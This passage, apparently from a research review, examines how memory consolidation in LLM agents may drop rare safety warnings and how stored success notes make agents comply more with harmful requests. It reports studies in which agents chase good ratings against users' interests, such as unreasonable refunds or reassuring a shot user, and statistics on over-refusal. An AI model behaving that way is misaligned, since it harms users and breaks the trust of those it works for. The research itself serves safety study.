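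In *Use and Disuse*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to combine the benefits of both approaches. Their agent works from summaries, but each summary links to the messages it replaced, so the agent can open it to recover the details. On a test of reasoning over long histories, the agent answered 41 per cent of questions correctly when it could open its summaries and 27 per cent when it could not. Removing the step that summarises older history also reduced accuracy on a task of choosing software tools, from 78.7 to 65.7 per cent.

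This arrangement keeps the raw record of the database accident available indefinitely, much as an unpredictable event would stay in the episodic store under complementary learning systems theory. However, the summaries the agent reads become vaguer about anything it has not used for a long time, and a warning may go unused for months because the agent has avoided the danger. If the summary no longer mentions the script, the agent has no reason to open the raw record.

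An engineer could address this by prioritising warnings in retrieval. In one test, Zerhoudi and colleagues tagged safety rules by topic and always returned those matching the question's topic first, then filled the remaining places by similarity. The first 20 results contained 96 per cent of the applicable rules, compared with 67 per cent when the same search ranked everything by similarity. The tags still have to be right, because if somebody files the database warning under "clean-up scripts", it won't appear when the agent is about to make the same mistake during a data migration.

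### Is rarity itself the cause?

All of this could happen to common lessons as well as rare ones. To show that consolidation specifically loses rare lessons, an experiment would have to separate how often something happened from how hard it was to summarise.

Jayaram and colleagues at IBM used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write 290 lessons from 147 practice tasks in AppWorld. They merged lessons only where these amounted to the same advice, which left 191 guidelines. They also recorded how many lessons each guideline came from, and 144 came from a single lesson.

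They then compared different selections of these guidelines on 168 new tasks. Without any guidelines, the model completed 79.8 per cent.

| Guidelines given to DeepSeek-V3.2 | Improvement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A summary of 12 rules | 2.9 |
| The 47 based on two or more lessons | 5.9 |
| All 191 | 9.5 |

The 12 rules came from an earlier version of the system, which asked the model for a small set of highly relevant rules. Jayaram and colleagues conclude that a summariser drops situational lessons "precisely because each occurred once", and that those lessons held most of the value.

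The results fit that explanation but do not establish it. Adding the 144 one-off guidelines to the 47 repeated ones raised the number of completed tasks from 144 to 150, a gain just above the team's noise threshold of about five. The full set also contained four times as many guidelines, so some of the benefit may have come from quantity. A fairer comparison would replace the 47 repeated guidelines with 47 one-off ones. Also, none of the lessons was specifically about safety.

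A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, completed 51.2 per cent of tasks when given all 199 of its own guidelines and 55.4 per cent when given about 29 chosen for each task. The selection always included guidelines based on at least three lessons, and included those based on fewer only if they came from a similar task.

A lesson's frequency was a poor guide to whether it was right. One popular guideline was to keep requesting pages of results until a page contained fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20 when the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page. Rewording that guideline by hand raised success on the hardest tasks from 66.7 to 73.0 per cent. An earlier version of the software had silently deleted the frequency count while merging notes, so nobody could have told which lessons were rare.

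Some systems make frequency an explicit condition for consolidation. In *RecMem*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2026) store each exchange with a user unchanged and use a language model to consolidate it only after enough similar exchanges have accumulated, typically four or five. This reduces the cost of building the memory by up to 87 per cent. They explain that a higher threshold favours more frequent patterns, while a lower one improves coverage of subtle details. A one-off warning would never reach the threshold, but it would stay in the raw store, where the agent can still search for it. Given how rewriting affected the notes in other experiments, leaving it there may be better. The greater risk is that the warning resembles an existing summary, because the system would then merge the two straight away, and one accident could end up as a detail in a long account of routine clean-ups.

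Other systems delete notes that the agent rarely uses. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls this frequency-based forgetting, and adds that many systems avoid deleting certain memories when storage is cheap. Infrequent use of a warning may be a sign that it has worked, because the agent now avoids the danger.

*TRUSTMEM* (2026) found that omission was the most frequent error in consolidation, ahead of distorted and invented facts. Its system, trained to avoid such errors, still left something out in about 8 per cent of updates but distorted something in only 0.14 per cent. These figures do not show whether the omitted facts were rare.

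There is also a theoretical reason to expect agents to lose rare lessons. Colaco and Lahjouji describe the consolidator's task as minimising the average loss on future tasks within a fixed amount of space. Suppose two notes are equally long. One prevents a failure in one task in 50, and the other prevents a disaster in one task in 1,000. If every failure counts as 1, the first note reduces the average loss by 0.02 and the second by 0.001. The second is worth keeping over the first only if the disaster counts as at least 20 ordinary failures. A consolidator that uses only success rates would discard the second note, which is the correct choice by that measure.

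This argument predicts what an ideal consolidator would do with a badly chosen goal, but it does not show that actual language models behave this way when asked to tidy their notes. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that aggressive compression can "lose rare but vital facts", and lists as an open question how to guarantee that safety-critical records survive.

None of these studies ran a direct test, which would be fairly simple. An experimenter could plant the same warning in one session or in ten, keep its wording and the total amount of experience the same, and count how often it survives repeated consolidation with its conditions intact. Repeating the test with a harmless fact would also show whether the consolidator is more likely to keep a lesson because it prevents harm.

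## When remembered successes make agents less cautious

Consolidation could make an agent less safe even if every warning survives. Suppose the coding agent still has its note about the clean-up script, word for word, alongside 200 notes on how to finish clean-up jobs quickly. If someone then asks it to delete a colleague's files, almost everything it reads will be about getting the job done, so it may act less cautiously.

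### Notes from harmless tasks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave agents only harmless tasks, let them store what they learned as notes, and then tested them on harmful tasks. The language models' weights never changed, so new learning could not have overwritten the refusals learned in training.

The study used two memory systems. Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable procedures from a fixed set of tasks and then stops. ReasoningBank keeps adding short lessons as the agent works, from both failures and successes. With either system, the agent received three notes at each step.

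BrowserART is a test of 100 harmful tasks for agents that use a web browser. With notes from Agent Workflow Memory, GPT-4o's compliance with these tasks rose from 37 to 50 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 17 to 23 per cent. Claude's six-point increase could be due to chance, but compliance rose for all seven models on all three tests, including one set in a simulated household. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may respond differently.

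With ReasoningBank, most of the rise in harmful compliance came early, and none of the models returned to its starting level. In a run of more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's rate on a web test rose from about 52 to just over 55 per cent.

Adding notes also lengthens the prompt, which can change a model's behaviour whatever the notes contain. To check for this effect, Zhao and colleagues removed the ReasoningBank notes and padded the instructions to the same average length.

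| Harmful compliance (%) | No notes | With notes | Padded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, web | 37.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, web | 17.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o, household | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, household | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |

Length therefore explains little of the effect, although padding produced about a third of GPT-4o's rise in the household. The padding only restated the instructions, so this control cannot show whether notes about completing tasks are worse than other notes. Notes of the same length about tasks the agent had rightly abandoned would be a closer comparison.

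Retrieving more notes made agents less safe, although each note was harmless. In the household setting, agents that retrieved seven or nine notes at a time complied with more harmful tasks than agents that retrieved one or three.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents learn from such notes how to act, but not when to hold back. In two examples, the agent applied sensible advice to the wrong tasks. When told to light a candle and put it in a cabinet, it planned to do so, citing a note about finding and activating key components, such as lights. In the other example, it used a note about following steps in sequence to plan how to open a cabinet and break a window.

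Some of the increase may reflect greater ability rather than less caution, because an agent that was already willing to attempt a harmful task may have failed only because it formatted its plan badly. Annotators looked at cases where notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For GPT-4o, they attributed 5 per cent of these cases on BrowserART and 26 per cent in the household to repaired formatting. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the household, the figure was 39 per cent.

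### When harmless experience makes agents safer

Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, found the opposite. All seven open-weight models they tested became safer when they completed up to 20 harmless tasks before a harmful request in the same session. Llama-3.1-8B responded safely to 6 per cent of harmful requests at the start of a session and 58 per cent after 20 tasks. The safest model improved from 83 to 92 per cent. The models also improved by an average of 8 points on Agent-SafetyBench, a test on which Zhao's agents had become less safe.

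The form of the experience may explain the difference. Zhao's agents read short lessons, while Sun's agents had the full record of the session. When Sun and colleagues replaced the agents' replies with random text but kept the users' requests, safety still improved. On average, keeping only the requests also helped more than keeping only the replies. Notes about methods leave out most of what users asked for, so replacing the record with such notes could remove the part that makes an agent more careful.

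If so, consolidation itself would cause some of the harm, and raw episodes might be safer as well as more accurate. But the two studies differ in other ways. They used mostly different models, and Sun's harmless tasks involved the same tools as the harmful request that followed. Neither study compared raw records with notes from the same sessions.

A third study had mixed results. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, had GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B build up memories from harmless tasks in science, maths, coding and tool use. After each task, the agent learned only whether its answer was correct. They describe the usual way of updating such a memory as

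new memory = old memory + {(task, strategy), if task reward > threshold}

The rule includes nothing about safety, so a strategy that succeeds by cutting a corner stays in memory.

With ReasoningBank, GPT-5.2's score on a test of safety, robustness and privacy in tool use fell from 75.8 to 58.1 per cent. Its score on a similar test for coding hardly changed (84.6 and 84.4 per cent). Qwen3-32B instead lost about 7 points in coding and only 1 in tool use. A memory built from harmless tasks can therefore make an agent less trustworthy, but it doesn't always, and there is no simple rule in these results for when it will.

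### Chasing good ratings

A memory can also record how well people rated the agent's past actions. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of rated actions, followed by a new request. In 72 per cent of cases, on average across seven models, the agent chose an action that had been rated well before but went against the interests of the user or the business, which never happened without the histories. In one case, a medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and advised them to breathe deeply.

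The cases were designed to tempt the agents, so 72 per cent is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. The result does show that a record of success can mislead an agent that would otherwise have acted sensibly.

Shao and colleagues also tested a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B. After three rounds of distilling strategies from ordinary software problems, it refused 54.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4. It fulfilled 20.6 per cent, up from 0.6, and neither refused nor fulfilled the remaining quarter. Telling the agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, raised refusals to 66.9 per cent. A similar instruction reduced the harmful choices in the ratings cases from 72 to 51 per cent.

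The change can be sudden. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, another agent behaved steadily until round 60, when its unsafe responses rose sharply. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The researchers tested it with only ten requests every ten rounds, so the size and timing of the change are approximate.

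That single refund had a lasting effect, so a rare experience can still influence an agent. But the refund brought a reward, and the simulation did not test whether one disastrous refund would have made the agent equally cautious.

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, tested the effect of biased ratings on nine models. They gave each model a mixture of correct and misleading notes, then three rounds of related requests, and stored its response after each round. In one version, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticised careful answers. In the first round, the models responded unsafely about 76 per cent of the time without this feedback and 75 per cent with it. By the third round, the figures were 80 and 88 per cent. (These averages come from the results for individual models, which do not match two of the averages in the paper's text.)

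The gap of 8 points in the third round is better evidence than the rise between rounds. On tool-use tasks, Qwen3-32B's rate of unsafe responses rose from 78 to 89 per cent over the three rounds even without memory, so the later requests must have been harder to handle safely.

On those tasks, memory made little difference to Qwen3-32B, but it mattered more when models answered questions. In the third round, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 21 per cent of questions without memory and 55 per cent with it. The experimenters had planted misleading notes, however, so we can infer little from this result about ordinary successes.

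Xie and colleagues describe a pattern more relevant to consolidation, which they call "success-only recall." The agent's notes describe gains from risky investments but not losses, and the agent underestimates the risk. A consolidator that kept only rewarded episodes could produce such a record without anyone planting it, even if every note was true.

### Storing refusals as well

If notes about completing tasks make agents less cautious, notes about refusing might restore some caution. Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into the agents' experience and controlled whether the resulting notes described refusals, completed tasks or both. Notes about completing harmful tasks increased compliance with harmful requests. Notes about refusals reduced it, even when mixed with notes about completed harmful tasks, but agents then succeeded at fewer harmless tasks.

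They interpret this loss as over-refusal, the same problem that replayed refusals can cause in fine-tuning. But they measured how many tasks succeeded and didn't count refusals. Since the agent read only three notes at a time, a note about refusing may instead have taken the place of a useful one.

Sun and colleagues began sessions with up to 20 harmful requests, each followed by a short refusal, then gave the agent ordinary tasks and counted how many it refused. After 20 of these examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused 15 per cent of ordinary tasks, up from none at the start, while Qwen3-30B refused fewer than 1 per cent. On the researchers' own set of harmful tasks, the examples raised safe responses to between 90 and 99 per cent. But on AgentHarm, another set of harmful tasks, Qwen3-30B's safe responses fell from 63 to 22 per cent. Examples of refusal can therefore cause over-refusal and do not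 always make an agent safer.

Over-refusal may be avoidable if the memory also includes harmless examples. *Membrane* (2026) describes a safety filter whose memory contrasts harmful requests with harmless counterparts. Adding this memory cut mistaken refusals by more than 40 per cent on two tests and barely changed the share of harmful requests blocked (89.5 per cent without the memory and 89.7 per cent with it). Similarly, the coding agent might store the clean-up that wiped the database alongside a similar one that was safe, and record the setting that made the difference.

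### Does consolidation produce such a memory?

These experiments varied what agents stored or retrieved. They show that a memory made up mostly of completed tasks can make an agent less cautious, but they don't show that offline consolidation produces such a memory. In Zhao's main experiment, all the stored experience came from harmless tasks, so there were no refusals for a consolidator to drop. Shao and colleagues wrote the histories for their 40 cases themselves.

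For consolidation to cause harm in this way, it has to change the mix of notes, and the new mix has to change how the agent behaves. As a rough approximation,

effect on harmful compliance = change in the share of success notes × effect of that share on compliance

The studies mostly concern how the mix of remembered successes and refusals affects behaviour. If consolidation keeps both in their original proportions, it causes no harm through a change in the mix.

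A small change in the share of notes that record refusals could matter when an agent reads only a few notes. Suppose 10 per cent of the notes record refusals and the agent reads three at random. The chance that at least one of the three records a refusal is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. If consolidation reduces the share to 2 per cent, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 per cent. Real systems usually choose notes by relevance, so experimenters would need to record which notes the agent reads.

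An experiment could test both steps by starting with the same 200 recorded sessions for every agent. In 180 of them, an agent completes a harmless task, and in the other 20 it rightly refuses or stops. The researchers would then build four memories of equal length from these sessions.

| Memory | What it would help to test |
|---|---|
| Raw records of randomly chosen sessions | Whether writing notes makes an agent less cautious |
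| Notes on randomly chosen sessions | Whether shortening the record is enough to do so |
| Notes that a consolidator selects to improve task success | Whether selecting for success does further harm |
| Notes that a consolidator selects to improve success and prevent harm | Whether a different goal avoids that harm |

The researchers would count the refusals left in each memory, freeze the memories, and test the agents on harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and ordinary tasks. If selecting for success made an agent less cautious than random selection did, they could replace some of its success notes with the missing refusals. If the agent became cautious again, they would know that the mix of successes and refusals in its memory was responsible.

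The agents would then go back to work and consolidate their new sessions, because the effect might reinforce itself. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which stored lessons shape an agent's behaviour, and records of that behaviour shape the next lessons. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that errors in stored records can spread to later tasks. An agent that refuses less often has fewer refusals to store, so its memory could fill with successes even if the consolidator kept successes and refusals in proportion to how often they occurred. To separate this loop from the consolidator's choices, the researchers could give a second set of agents a fixed series of new sessions that did not depend on their behaviour.
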